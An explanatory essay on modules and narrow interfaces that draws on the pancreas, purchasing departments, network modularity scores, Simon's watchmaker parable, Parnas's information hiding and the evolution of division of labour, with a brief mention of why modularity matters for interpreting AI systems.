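# Modules with narrow interfaces: organs, company departments and the search for modules in AI systems

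## What modules and interfaces are

A module is a part of a system whose elements interact strongly with one another and exchange little with the rest of the system. The usual examples are the heart and the liver in biology, and the accounts office and the warehouse in business. A module's interface is everything that passes between it and the rest of the system. The interface is narrow when what passes is little and simple compared with what goes on inside the module. Researchers study why so many complex systems consist of modules and what disadvantages this division has. They have recently also begun to study modularity in systems that nobody designed piece by piece, such as trained AI models.

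Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, a review of work in AI and neuroscience, counts a system as modular if its subsystems have strong internal connections and weak connections to one another. The "Modularity" section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* instead defines modularity by whether people can understand the parts separately. A part can meet the first definition but not the second, because having few links to the outside does not make its inside easy to understand. Most disputes concern the first definition, because people can count links. Modules can also contain smaller modules. For example, a vertebrate consists of organ systems, which consist of organs, and so on down through tissues and cells to proteins.

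### Two examples at the boundary

The human pancreas does two jobs. About 85 per cent of its mass makes digestive juice (Pandol, 2015, *Normal Pancreatic Function*). The islets, small clusters of cells scattered through that tissue, release insulin and other hormones into the blood.

Only a few things cross the boundary of the pancreas. Blood comes in through two main arterial supplies and leaves towards the liver. Lymph leaves alongside the blood vessels. Nerves carry pain signals out and instructions in. The blood brings hormones from the gut, chiefly secretin, which makes the duct cells release water and bicarbonate, and cholecystokinin, which makes the gland release its enzymes. Insulin, glucagon and a few other hormones leave in the blood. One duct system delivers the pancreatic juice, 1.5 to 3 litres a day according to GPnotebook's *Pancreas*, into the duodenum, the first stretch of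 the small intestine. An interface can be narrow even if its crossings are spread out. *Pancreatic Morphology, Immunology, and the Pathogenesis of Acute Pancreatitis* notes that the pancreas, unlike comparable organs, has no hilum, the single notch where vessels go in and out.

The intestine depends directly only on the juice the pancreas releases, but making that juice takes many steps inside the pancreas. The pancreas has a larger capacity for making protein than any other organ. Its cells assemble digestive enzymes, fold them, pack them into granules and hold them until a rise in calcium inside the cell triggers their release. Many of the enzymes remain inactive until they reach the duodenum, where an enzyme on the intestinal wall cuts one of them, trypsinogen, into its active form, which then activates the others. If they activate too early, the pancreas starts to digest itself, which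 is one cause of pancreatitis.

Transplant surgery shows how much of the list matters. *Whole-Organ Pancreas and Islets Transplantations in UK* (Martin, Alberti and colleagues, 2023) describes how surgeons put the donor pancreas in the right side of the pelvis, well away from its normal site. They join its arteries to one of the recipient's, its main vein to a large vein, and the attached piece of duodenum to the recipient's bowel. They leave the nerves cut. Patients can stop taking insulin immediately, and in almost 60 to 70 per cent of cases the effect lasts for years. According to *Current Status of Pancreas and Islet Cell Transplantation*, insulin release keeps its normal rhythm and two-phase response even without the nerves. The choice of vein matters somewhat, because draining the organ into the general circulation leaves the patient with too much insulin in the blood. Recipients also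 need drugs against rejection, so the interface includes the immune system's recognition of foreign tissue, which a diagram of the surgical connections would omit.

The islets look like a module within the pancreas, because surgeons can also extract them alone and infuse them into the vein that feeds the liver, where they settle. After a year in one large trial, 87 per cent of patients no longer had severe low blood sugar, and 52 per cent needed no insulin treatment. In the intact pancreas, though, blood from the islets flows straight into the digestive tissue around them, and the insulin it carries promotes enzyme production there. *Pancreatic endocrine and exocrine signaling and crosstalk in physiological and pathological status* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collects evidence that disease in either part spreads to the other. Chronic pancreatitis, for example, can end in the failure of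 both. Whether the pancreas is one module or two depends on how much exchange between its parts we count as little.

A purchasing department can be described in the same way. Its input is a requisition, a request to buy something. At CSU Dominguez Hills, the request has passed a budget check before a buyer sees it (*Purchase Process*, 2015). Purchasing staff may check it again. In *Order-Approval-Payment Process* (2025), they check the budget code, the signature and whether the request is reasonable. In the University of South Carolina's *Procure to Pay Business Cycle Flowchart*, a buyer then reviews the method of procurement, arranges the purchase and approves a purchase order. This order is most of the department's output. At York College, CUNY, copies go to accounts payable, the receiving department, the requesting department and, for items that need an inventory record, property management.

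The supplier's invoice can go straight to accounts payable, bypassing the purchasing department. Staff there compare it with the order and the receiving report, and pay if the three agree. What the buyer learned, such as which supplier delivers late and which always pads its first quotation, stays in the purchasing department.

Coupling is the degree to which a change in one part forces a change in another. The buyers can rank suppliers differently without anyone else having to do anything, but if they change how they number purchase orders, accounts payable cannot match invoices until its own staff adjust. Nearly all the coupling runs through one form, which also limits what people can communicate. A chemist who would accept a cheaper reagent may find no box on the form for saying so. LessWrong's *Modularity*, a collection of essays from a discussion site where much of the AI safety debate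 takes place, makes the general point that components whose boundaries are simple relative to their insides cannot share all their information, and coordination can fail as a result.

### Counting links

Modules are appealing partly because they reduce the number of links in a system. If each of 100 elements is connected to every other, the system has 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 links. If the elements are instead sorted into ten groups of ten, with every element connected to the others in its group and one link between each pair of groups, each group has 45 internal links and there are 45 links between groups. The total is 10 × 45 + 45 = 495, a tenth of the original number. The gap widens with size, so 200 elements have 19,900 links when all are connected to each other but only 1,090 when sorted into twenty groups of ten.

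Grouping the elements does reduce the number of links, but a message between elements in different groups may now need three steps instead of one, and the single link between two groups may have to carry a lot of traffic. The count also doesn't show whether the system could work without the 4,455 missing links, which depends on the task.

To say how modular a given network is, researchers most often use the modularity score, Q. It is the share of a network's links that lie inside groups, minus the share one would expect by chance. Write L for the number of links in the whole network. For each group, write l for the number of links inside it and d for the number of link ends attached to its members. Then

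Q = the sum over all groups of [ l/L − (d/2L)² ].

The second term, (d/2L)², is about the fraction of links that would have both ends in that group if someone cut every link in the middle and rejoined the loose ends at random.

Two triangles joined by a single link have seven links in total, six of them inside the triangles. Each triangle has two corners with two links and one with three, so it has seven of the fourteen link ends, or one half. If each triangle is a group, Q = 6/7 − ((1/2)² + (1/2)²), or about 0.36. Q depends on the grouping as well as the network. If the two corners that connect the triangles swap groups, only two links remain inside groups, and Q falls to 2/7 − 1/2, or about −0.21. Researchers therefore search for the grouping with the highest Q.

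With g equal groups and no links between them, Q is 1 − 1/g, so the maximum for two equal groups is 0.5. The ten groups of ten score about 0.81 out of a possible 0.9, while the same grouping applied to the fully connected system scores slightly below zero. The most obvious of Q's known faults is that it counts links without measuring what passes along them.

### Neural networks in brief

Much of the evidence about modules comes from artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI. A network consists of units that take in numbers from other units. Each unit multiplies each number by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds the results and turns the sum into a single output, its activation, which changes with the input. The weights are set by training and stay fixed while the network is in use. During training, a program runs the network on many examples, measures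 the error and adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce it. Nobody decides what any particular unit will do. To find out, researchers can use ablation, which means disabling some of the units and seeing which abilities suffer. This is like studying patients with brain injuries, except that researchers can choose the injury and undo it.

### Specialised is not the same as modular

Specialisation means that a part does one task rather than many, whereas modularity concerns how parts interact. Salatiello describes typical modules as specialised, sparsely interacting and largely autonomous. These properties can occur separately, although they occur together so often that they are easy to treat as one. Two branches of a bank may do identical work and rarely communicate, which is modularity without specialisation. A surgeon and an anaesthetist have different jobs but are not separate modules,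 because they exchange information throughout the operation.

One objection raised in online discussion of why modules evolve is that organs, the favourite example, show specialisation rather than modularity. Some cells pump blood and others digest food because each kind does its own job better. On this view, cells of the same kind sit together for logistical reasons, because digestive cells have to be where the food is and muscle fibres have to line up for their forces to add. If a body could teleport oxygen, sugar and signals, heart cells and gut cells might lie scattered at random, and every cell might have its own direct link to the lungs. A diagram of the connections would then not look modular, although the cells would be as specialised as before.

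To settle the question, one would have to measure what passes between cells within an organ and between cells in different organs, and check whether the first exceeds the second by more than closeness alone would produce. Even without a full map of these exchanges, we know that a pancreas transplanted into the pelvis can work with only a few blood vessels joined and no nerves connected. It therefore has a narrow interface and doesn't depend on its usual neighbours, so at least this organ is a module as well as a specialist. Being a single lump seems to matter less. *Effects of Nutrient Intake during Pregnancy and Lactation on the Endocrine Pancreas* mentions that in rodents the pancreas is a diffuse organ spread between the spleen, stomach and gut. The objection could still be right about causes, since interfaces in bodies may be narrow mainly because transport takes a lot of resources. If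 so, we shouldn't expect the same in a computer, where a link across the network takes no more resources than a link between neighbours.

An experiment on small networks shows the reverse case, again with one property present without the other. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built networks from two groups of 25 units, each densely connected inside, and showed each group a different handwritten digit. The correct answer depended on the digits and on whether both were odd or both even. Ideally, each group would recognise its own digit and receive a single bit of information about the other. Béna and Goodman varied p, the fraction of possible links between the groups that were present, which for this design gives Q = (1 − p)/2(1 + p). They then tested for specialisation in three ways, including ablation.

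Even with Q above 0.4, out of a maximum of 0.5, the groups specialised only weakly. By the formula, a Q of 0.4 means that one in nine possible cross-links is still present, or about 69 of 625 in each direction, which is a lot for carrying one bit. Specialisation rose sharply only when almost no cross-links remained. It was also stronger when units were scarce, and weaker when the two digits tended to be the same. These toy networks prove little about large ones, but they do show that we can't infer what parts do from how they connect.

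### Modules of the mind

In the philosophy of psychology, Jerry Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) listed nine marks of a mental module, among them speed, automatic operation and domain specificity, which is roughly specialisation. The most important mark is informational encapsulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009, revised July 2025) describes a system as encapsulated to the extent that it cannot draw on information stored elsewhere in the mind while it processes its inputs. A fully encapsulated system has only those inputs and its own store of information. The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with arrowheads pointing in opposite directions. Someone who has measured the lines still sees one as longer, so the knowledge evidently does not reach the visual system. Fodor added that the intermediate steps of such a system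 are mostly closed to consciousness, so the module has a narrow interface, with limits on both what gets in and what gets out.

Critics doubt that perception is so closed. In the McGurk effect, people who hear "ba" while watching a mouth say "ga" report hearing "da", so what they see changes what they hear. A defender can answer that speech perception is one module that takes in both sound and sight. This is a choice about where to draw a module's boundary, like choosing whether to count the pancreas as one module or two. That answer does not work for every case. People who see one flash along with two beeps often report two flashes, and the Encyclopedia finds no plausible single system to draw the boundary around.

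### The question about evolution

Researchers in agent foundations, a branch of AI safety that studies the theory of goal-directed systems, became interested in modules through a puzzle about evolution. Evolution produced organs. Engineers have long imitated evolution with genetic algorithms, programs that generate many random designs, keep those that do a task best, copy them with small random changes and repeat. The resulting designs often work well, but in many of them nearly everything connects to everything else.

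*Evolution of Modularity*, a 2019 essay by John Wentworth based on a chapter of Uri Alon's systems biology textbook, contrasts the modularity of living things with the designs that genetic algorithms produce. Biologists can swap the receptor circuits of bacteria so that they follow different chemicals, and can turn a fly's antennae into legs by manipulating particular genes. Designs from genetic algorithms are rarely this modular, though experimenters have obtained modular ones under special conditions. Wentworth's example of a less modular biological system is the ribosome, the cell's machine for building proteins, most of whose pieces have no obvious separate function. The puzzle is why some systems are modular and others are not. The answer matters for AI safety because, according to LessWrong's short entry on modularity, the more modular a system is, the better the chance of understanding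 its thinking in high-level terms.

There are four competing views of what modules are good for. The first is that they make a complex system easier to build and change. The second is that they allow specialisation, because some jobs interfere with each other so much that separate parts do them better, which would explain why bodies have organs. The third is that communication takes time and effort, so elements that must exchange a lot of information end up together, as in a company department, and communicate little with the rest of the system. The fourth view favours integration, on the grounds that a narrow interface keeps useful information from the rest of the system and that dividing a system often does more harm than good.

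## The argument that modules make complex systems easier to build and change

The argument that modules make a complex system easier to build and change goes back to Herbert Simon. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) argued that complex things whose parts are themselves made of parts take far less time to come into existence than complex things without parts. He argued that this is why most of the complex things we find are made of such parts.

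### The two watchmakers

In Simon's parable, two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of about 1,000 parts each, and customers keep phoning them. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and if he puts an unfinished one down to answer the phone, it falls to pieces. Hora first makes stable subassemblies of ten parts. He then joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and ten of the larger ones into a watch. When the phone rings, he loses only the subassembly he is working on, so he prospers while Tempus loses his shop.

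Suppose the phone has a 1 per cent chance of ringing at each step, where a step is an attempt to add one part. Let E(n) be the average number of steps it takes to finish an assembly of n parts. The watchmaker must first get to n − 1 parts and then take one more step. One time in a hundred the phone rings during that step and he has to start again from nothing. So

E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + 0.01 × E(n),

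and since E(0) is zero, E(n) = (0.99⁻ⁿ − 1) / 0.01.

For Tempus, n is 1,000. His chance of getting through a thousand steps without a call is about 43 in a million, so he starts about 23,000 watches for each one he finishes. An attempt lasts 100 steps on average, so each finished watch takes about 2.3 million steps. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies: 100 from single parts, 10 from subassemblies, and the watch itself. Each takes him 10.57 steps on average, or about 1,170 for the whole watch. Tempus therefore needs nearly 2,000 times as many steps as Hora.

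Simon's own figure was about 4,000. He multiplied three ratios: the number of assemblies (1 to 111), the number of attempts per finished assembly (about 20,000 to 1) and the work lost in each interruption (100 parts to 5). His mistake was in the last ratio. Hora loses about five parts' work when a call interrupts him, but nine in ten of his attempts are uninterrupted and take all ten steps. His average attempt takes 9.56 steps, and using 9.56 instead of 5 lowers the answer to about 2,000. The error doesn't weaken the argument, and Simon warned against taking the number seriously.

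The frequency of the calls matters much more. If the phone rings only once in 10,000 steps, Tempus needs about 1,052 steps and Hora about 1,111, because Hora has to do extra joining. They need the same number of steps when the phone rings roughly once in 5,000 steps. The economist Richard Langlois makes the same point in *Imprisoning Complexity in Modules* (2023). He argues that if calls were extremely rare, Hora would have no advantage, and Tempus might make the more accurate watch.

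Simon added a second example, a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each. A thief who tries combinations blindly needs fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can solve the dials one at a time, in about 500 attempts. The clicks help because the thief learns which dials are already right, not because they keep finished work from falling apart. Simon thought that partial results help people prove theorems in the same way, and he was unsure whether the watch or the safe was the better model of evolution.

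### Rooms and cubicles

Simon also described how a system with parts behaves once it exists. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are strong and those between its parts are weak but not negligible. His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between the rooms are good but imperfect insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. After several hours, the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days, the temperature is almost the same throughout the building.

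The rates at which heat flows between the cubicles form a matrix. The example below uses invented numbers for two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. Each entry gives the change in one cubicle's temperature, in degrees per hour, for every degree of difference between it and another cubicle.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **A2** | 1 | – | 0.05 | 0 |
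| **B1** | 0 | 0.05 | – | 1 |
| **B2** | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |

The large entries lie in two square blocks along the diagonal, one for each room, and the other entries are small or zero. If the four cubicles start at 30, 20, 14 and 8 degrees, after three hours they are at about 24.3, 24.0, 12.0 and 11.7. After four days they are all within a tenth of a degree of 18.

Simon proposed that each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. The rate at which room B warms up depends on how warm room A is overall, and hardly at all on which of A's cubicles was the hot one. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building. Someone who wants to understand or rearrange one room can therefore ignore nearly all the detail of the other, which is the practical benefit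 of a narrow interface.

Very few conceivable matrices have this form, but Simon believed it was common in nature and society. He allowed for exceptions, such as consumers, whose spending is strongly linked to most industries. He also suspected that the form might seem common partly because of our limits as observers. If some important complex systems lack such parts, we may fail to notice or understand them.

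### Hiding the decisions that may change

Programmers can choose where to divide a system, and by 1972 they routinely divided large programs into modules. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), the computer scientist David Parnas observed that writers on the subject usually gave no advice about where to divide a program, and that many of the systems most notorious for their problems were highly modular.

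He compared two ways of dividing a small program that makes an index. The program reads lines of text, produces every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the results in alphabetical order. For example, given the line "narrow interfaces help", it prints "help narrow interfaces", "interfaces help narrow" and "narrow interfaces help".

One division follows the order of the work, with modules for reading the lines, making the shifts, sorting and printing, and another that runs these in turn. Parnas thought most programmers would choose this division. All its modules use the same tables in memory, so everyone who writes one has to know exactly how the tables are laid out. In the other division, a separate module stores the lines and no other module touches the tables. A module that needs a character calls a function with three numbers (the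 line, the word within the line and the character within the word) and gets the character back. The shifting and sorting modules work the same way, and the rest of the program does not depend on how or when they do their work.

Parnas then went through five decisions that programmers might later want to change, and asked which modules they would have to rewrite.

| Decision | Modules to rewrite if the division follows the steps | Modules to rewrite if each module hides a decision |
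|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all lines in memory | All | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | All | Line storage |
| Making an index of the shifts instead of storing them in full | Shifting, sorting, output | Shifting |
| Sorting everything once, in advance | Sorting, output | Sorting |

Parnas called his principle information hiding. Designers first list the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, then give each one to a module whose interface reveals as little about it as possible. He advised against starting from a flowchart of the steps, which programmers had learned to do. He also found a fault in his own preferred design. The shifting module's interface specified the order of the shifts. Nobody needed that order, and specifying it ruled out a version that produced the shifts already sorted.

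The evidence is modest, because a good programmer could write the whole index program in a week or two, and Parnas admitted that his claim about which version was easier to understand was subjective. Modules can also slow a program down, because a program that makes a separate function call for every character spends much of its time switching between modules. Parnas's remedy was a tool that would insert the code of one module directly into another before the program ran. The two versions of the program could then be identical when they run. The modules would exist only in the text that people read and edit, and someone who examined the running program might not be able to find them.

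IBM had tried the opposite policy in the 1960s, when it wrote the operating system for its System/360 computers. As Langlois recounts, the project's manager, Fred Brooks, wanted every programmer to see everything, and gave each of them a workbook that documented the entire system. Within six months the workbook was about five feet thick, and everyone had to file some 150 pages of changes by hand each day. The team switched to microfiche. In his 1975 book on the project, Brooks still dismissed Parnas's proposal as radical.

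### Modules as options

Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, two business scholars at Harvard, worked out what this freedom to change is worth in money. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002) treats each hidden module as an option in the financial sense, a right to do something without an obligation to do it. Designers can try a new version of a module and keep the old one if the new one isn't better. Without modules, they have to accept or reject a new version of the whole design.

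Suppose a product has ten parts, and a redesign of any part is equally likely to raise the product's value by 10 or to lower it by 10. If the parts are modules, the designers can keep the improvements and discard the rest, so each part gains 5 on average and the product gains 50. If the parts are not modules, the designers must take all ten changes or none. They reject the redesign if it makes the product worse overall, but the good and bad changes largely cancel, so the average gain is only about 12. Assuming the redesign work costs the same in both cases, modules are worth having if they cost less than about 38 to set up.

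Further attempts also add value, though less each time. With two independent attempts at each module, the average gain per module rises from 5 to 7.5, and with three it rises to 8.75. *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics* gives the general rule that the value depends on the expected best result of k parallel attempts. Greater uncertainty increases this value because designers can discard the failures. If a redesign could add or subtract 20 instead of 10, the average gain would double. Clark and Baldwin value a module by how much better it might become, how much each experiment costs and how far other modules depend on its design. They add up these values and subtract the cost of creating the modular architecture.

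The example assumes that the ten redesigns succeed or fail independently. If they all succeeded or failed together, the product without modules would also gain 50 on average, so the modules would add nothing. Rodrigues and Armada (2005), in *The Valuation of Modular Projects*, extend Baldwin and Clark's method to account for such correlations.

### Confining complexity

Langlois writes that complexity in a modular system is "imprisoned" within subsystems, so a change in one place has little effect in distant places. Modules with no links at all could not cooperate, so a modular system in his sense keeps a common interface, a few elements with which all the modules can communicate, while the modules never communicate directly with one another. The interface should contain only assumptions that are unlikely to change. His largest example is the price system, which lets billions of people trade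 without knowing much about one another's business.

Langlois thinks the main advantage of Hora's stable subassemblies is that Hora can improve them one at a time, though they do also protect him from phone calls. People can also combine existing modules in new ways, which Langlois thinks matters most of all. In *Cognition, Institutions, Near Decomposability*, Egidi and Marengo use monkeys to illustrate how ready-made parts make some results far more likely and others impossible. Monkeys with pencils and paper produce scribbles. With a typewriter they will occasionally produce an English word, and with tiles that have words on them they may now and then produce a short sentence, but they can no longer draw anything.

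Langlois qualifies the argument. Finding a good division costs money before it brings any benefit, and programmers who know how another module works inside have a constant incentive to bypass its interface. If conditions are stable, leaving a tangled system alone can be cheaper. Intel knew that it did not fully understand the interdependencies in its old chip factories, so when it built new ones it copied the old ones exactly, down to the colour of the bathroom walls.

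### Does the argument fit evolution?

Animals grow from a single cell rather than being assembled from finished organs, and their ancestors changed little by little, each of them alive and complete. Nothing in this history corresponds to a half-built watch that falls apart when its maker is interrupted. Simon conceded as much in *The Structure of Complexity in an Evolving World* (2000), the abstract of a workshop talk. He wrote that many-celled organisms mostly formed when similar cells stayed together after division and then specialised, and yet they are nearly decomposable. Egidi and Marengo make a similar observation about the economy, where modules most often come from dividing an existing whole.

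Simon replied with an argument about how systems change instead of how they are assembled. In *Near decomposability and the speed of evolution*, Simon (2002) argues that under mutation and natural selection, nearly decomposable organisms gain fitness much faster than others. Suppose a mutation improves one organ and has a one in ten chance of harming each other organ it affects. If it affects twenty others, it has only a 12 per cent chance of harming none of them, but if it affects two, the chance is 81 per cent. Callebaut (2007), in *Herbert Simon's Silent Revolution*, describes a 1999 simulation by Frenken and colleagues that supports Simon, in which the nearly decomposable organisms soon became fitter than the others and displaced them.

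This reply explains why modular organisms would outcompete others once they existed, but not how they came to exist. Natural selection favours organisms that do well now, whether or not their descendants will be easy to improve. Lee Altenberg, who spoke at the same workshop as Simon, proposed that modularity comes from the way genomes acquire new genes. A new gene lasts only if it brings some benefit without disrupting what already works, so over time a genome accumulates genes with limited effects. Another proposed explanation is modularly varying goals, which change over time but combine the same subproblems in new ways.

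Callebaut also reports objections to the parable from philosophers of biology. William Wimsatt doubted that a system still divides along its original lines after a long period of selection, and James Griesemer argued that the parable leaves out how organisms develop. Callebaut considers the question open. Evolution can manage without modules in some cases. Langlois contrasts bird flight, in which everything interacts with everything else, with the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which succeeded because they separated propulsion from control.

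Hora's method also requires groups of ten parts that hold together by themselves. Simon claimed only that complex systems evolve much faster if stable intermediate forms are available. Nature provides many of these. Atoms combine into stable molecules, and *Evolution of Modularity* mentions that pieces of proteins keep their function when biologists fuse them to other proteins. But some problems, such as opening the safe that doesn't click, have no stable or even recognisable partial solutions, and for those the argument gives no reason to expect modules.

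Even when good modules are possible, designers may choose bad ones. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004), in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, simulated designers who try to improve a system without knowing its true structure. Too few modules slowed the designers down and could leave them stuck with an inferior design. Too many did more damage, because each improvement to one module disrupted others, and the system could keep changing without improving. Defenders of modules can reply that this is an objection only to bad divisions. Parnas offered a way to find good ones, but it relies on knowing which decisions are likely to change. Designers who don't know this yet would do better to start with a few large modules and split them as they learn.

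## The argument from specialisation: why bodies have organs

Animals aren't assembled from parts, so an explanation of organs has to show how they benefit the animal that already has them. One influential explanation comes from economics. In 1827 the French zoologist Henri Milne-Edwards compared the body of a polyp, a very simple water animal, to a workshop where all the workers do the same job. Every part of a polyp can sense, contract, feed and grow into a new polyp, so extra parts only let it do more of the same work. In higher animals, different organs do different jobs. *La metáfora de la división del trabajo* (Labrador-Montero, 2025) shows that Milne-Edwards openly borrowed this "division of physiological labour" from the economists of his day.

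Milne-Edwards thought dividing work among organs was useful because an organ with several jobs does each of them imperfectly. He believed that species never change and used the idea only to rank animals from lower to higher, but Darwin used it in his theory of evolution. The physiologist Claude Bernard objected that an additional organ does a new job rather than doing an old one better. If so, we can't compare animals with and without the organ as though they did the same work.

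The evolutionary biologist Günter Wagner asked why organisms have parts rather than being a single mass of tissue that does everything. In *The biological role of homologues* (1995), he proposed that body parts are building blocks that contribute independently to an organism's performance. This is close to Simon's argument that selection can improve one part without disturbing the rest.

In *Organs*, the biology blogger profmcinerney argues instead that bodies have parts because parts keep damage local. In the 1970s Antonio García-Bellido and colleagues marked single patches of cells in developing flies and watched how far their descendants spread. The patches grew up to certain boundaries and never crossed them, so a cell that starts to grow abnormally in one compartment usually doesn't affect neighbouring compartments. People can also live after losing a kidney, but that is because they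 have a spare, which is not the same as a module.

### When dividing the work pays

Milne-Edwards's claim that specialists do better holds only under a certain condition, which a model body of two cells can illustrate. The body needs two tasks done, such as feeding and moving. Each cell has one unit of effort to divide between them, and effort e on a task yields e^a. The body's fitness is the product of the total yields of the two tasks, so it is zero if either task gets no effort.

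If both cells are generalists and split their effort evenly, each task receives (1/2)^a from each cell. The total for each task is 2 × (1/2)^a, or 2^(1−a), and the fitness is the square of that, 4^(1−a). If each cell specialises in one task, both totals are 1 and so is the fitness. Specialising therefore gives higher fitness when a is greater than 1. Doubling the effort then more than doubles the result, which biologists call accelerating returns.

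The specialists' advantage also depends on the interface between them. Suppose generalists make everything where the body needs it, while specialists have to send their products elsewhere and only a share s arrives. The specialists' fitness then falls from 1 to s², and specialising gives higher fitness only if s is greater than 2^(1−a).

| Exponent a | Fitness of generalists | Fitness of specialists without losses | Share that must arrive for specialists to do better |
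|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | impossible |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | impossible |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | more than 71% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | more than 50% |

A good transport system can thus make specialisation worthwhile where a poor one would not. The same holds if the cells keep part of their output instead of losing it. *Topological constraints in early multicellularity favor reproductive division of labor* (Yanni, Jacobeen and colleagues, 2020) models groups in which every cell exchanges with every other. If each cell shares a fraction β of its output, the exponent has to exceed 1/β for specialisation to be worthwhile. For example, if cells share half of what they make, it has to exceed 2.

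Returns can accelerate for several reasons. One is that a task may yield nothing until a lot of effort has gone into it. In the volvocine algae, which live in small colonies, a cell must grow to the size of a whole daughter colony before it can reproduce. Another reason is that two tasks may interfere with each other. *The evolution of division of labour in structured and unstructured groups* (Cooper, Frost and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of cyanobacteria, which live by photosynthesis and also capture nitrogen from their surroundings. Photosynthesis releases oxygen, which destroys the enzymes that capture nitrogen. Some species grow in chains in which certain cells only capture nitrogen and don't reproduce, while the others photosynthesise and reproduce.

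The conditions that favour specialisation are often absent. The University of Vienna's *The Evolution of Division of Labour* (2012) describes a general model by Claus Rueffler, Joachim Hermisson and Wagner, who found these conditions surprisingly restrictive. A tooth that is excellent at cutting is bad at grinding, and the gain in cutting may not make up for the loss in grinding. Some green algae are colonies of a few dozen identical cells that all feed, swim and reproduce, and millipedes have many body segments that hardly differ. Simpson (2012), in *The evolutionary history of division of labour*, points out that many colonial animals have shown no division of labour in up to 500 million years.

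Rueffler and colleagues also found that the risk of damage favours generalists, because a body that loses its only specialist for a task can no longer do that task. This counts against damage control as a general explanation of organs. Boundaries between parts stop some kinds of damage from spreading, but once the parts have specialised, losing any one of them can be fatal. A person can live with one kidney, but not for long without a liver.

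### Who exchanges with whom

Yanni and colleagues found that specialisation can increase a group's fitness even without accelerating returns, if each cell exchanges with only a few others. They studied the division of labour between cells that reproduce and cells that help the others stay alive. Helpers can share what they produce, but no cell can do any of another cell's reproduction for it. To calculate the group's fitness, they multiplied each cell's ability to reproduce by the support it has, then added up the results.

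In one example, four cells form a ring. Returns are proportional to effort (an exponent of 1), and each cell divides the support it produces equally between itself and its two neighbours. Four generalists contribute 1/2 × 1/2 each, for a group score of 1. If helpers and reproducing cells alternate around the ring, each reproducing cell receives a third of each neighbour's output and contributes 2/3, for a group score of 4/3. Even with an exponent of 0.9, specialists score 1.33 and generalists 1.15.

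The ring helps because, with fewer links, more of the helpers' output reaches the cells that can use it. A helper doesn't reproduce, so it has no use for support. In the ring, it keeps a third of its output and sends the other two thirds to reproducing cells. If all four cells exchanged with one another, each helper would keep a quarter and send another quarter to the other helper, so only half would reach the reproducing cells. The group would then score exactly 1, the same as the generalists.

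This works only if the cells end up in the right places. If each cell in the ring becomes a helper or a reproducing cell with equal probability, the average score drops to 2/3. Cooper and colleagues showed that in groups of any structure, randomly assigned roles can evolve only if returns accelerate. Without accelerating returns, the cells need some way to coordinate, such as a chemical signal between neighbours, which has to evolve before or alongside the division of labour. Cooper and colleagues therefore suspect that accelerating returns came first in the cyanobacteria, which now use such signals to determine which cells capture nitrogen.

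They also found that specialisation does not require sparse links. A group in which everyone exchanges with everyone can specialise too, provided the helpers' work benefits the others more than it benefits the helpers. In one slime mould, for instance, some cells form a stalk that helps the remaining cells disperse.

These results apply best to plants, fungi and algae, whose early ancestors probably grew as chains or branching threads. Yanni and colleagues note that animals did not start this way. The argument that specialisation explains organs such as the liver and pancreas therefore still rests mainly on accelerating returns.

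### From scattered cells to organs

The two-cell calculation explains why cells differ when specialising is beneficial, but the different kinds could still be scattered all over the body. In amphioxus, a small fish-like relative of the vertebrates, the cells that make digestive enzymes sit singly among the other cells of the intestine. Vertebrates have the same kind of cell, but grouped in a pancreas. The function is therefore older than the organ. This answers Bernard's objection in this case, because we can compare two animals that do the same work with and without the organ.

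In *Metabolic complementation between cells drives the evolution of tissues and organs* (2024), Pavlicev, DiFrisco and colleagues ask why cells that had already specialised came together. Their hypothesis starts from the limits of a single cell. A cell can use a molecule of glucose for energy, for building material or for protection against chemical damage, but only for one of these. If it makes more enzymes, it has less left for its own upkeep, yet it needs more upkeep because the reactions that supply the extra energy produce reactive oxygen, which damages proteins and DNA.

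Now suppose the animal comes to need more of the cell's work, perhaps because it has switched to a more toxic food or grown so large that substances no longer diffuse through its body fast enough. The cell is already near its limit, but neighbouring cells of a different kind can supply substances it would otherwise have to make, such as lactate to burn, amino acids to build with, or the raw material for antioxidants. These supporting cells take over part of the specialist's upkeep, and the specialist puts the resources it saves into its main job.

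After that, the specialist can no longer survive alone, and the job belongs to the group of cells as a whole. The grouping may be temporary at first. Later, the animal evolves mechanisms that control the number and position of each kind of cell, and the cells come to depend on one another in further ways. Going back would now mean losing the function altogether, so the change works like a ratchet.

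This hypothesis differs from the two-cell model, in which identical cells divide up tasks. Here the cells were different from the start, and some take over the work of keeping others alive. The hypothesis also bears on the objection that organs are specialised rather than modular and that their cells sit together only for logistical reasons. If Pavlicev and colleagues are right, an organ's specialised cells cannot maintain themselves, so cells within the organ exchange far more with one another than with cells elsewhere, as the definition of a module requires.

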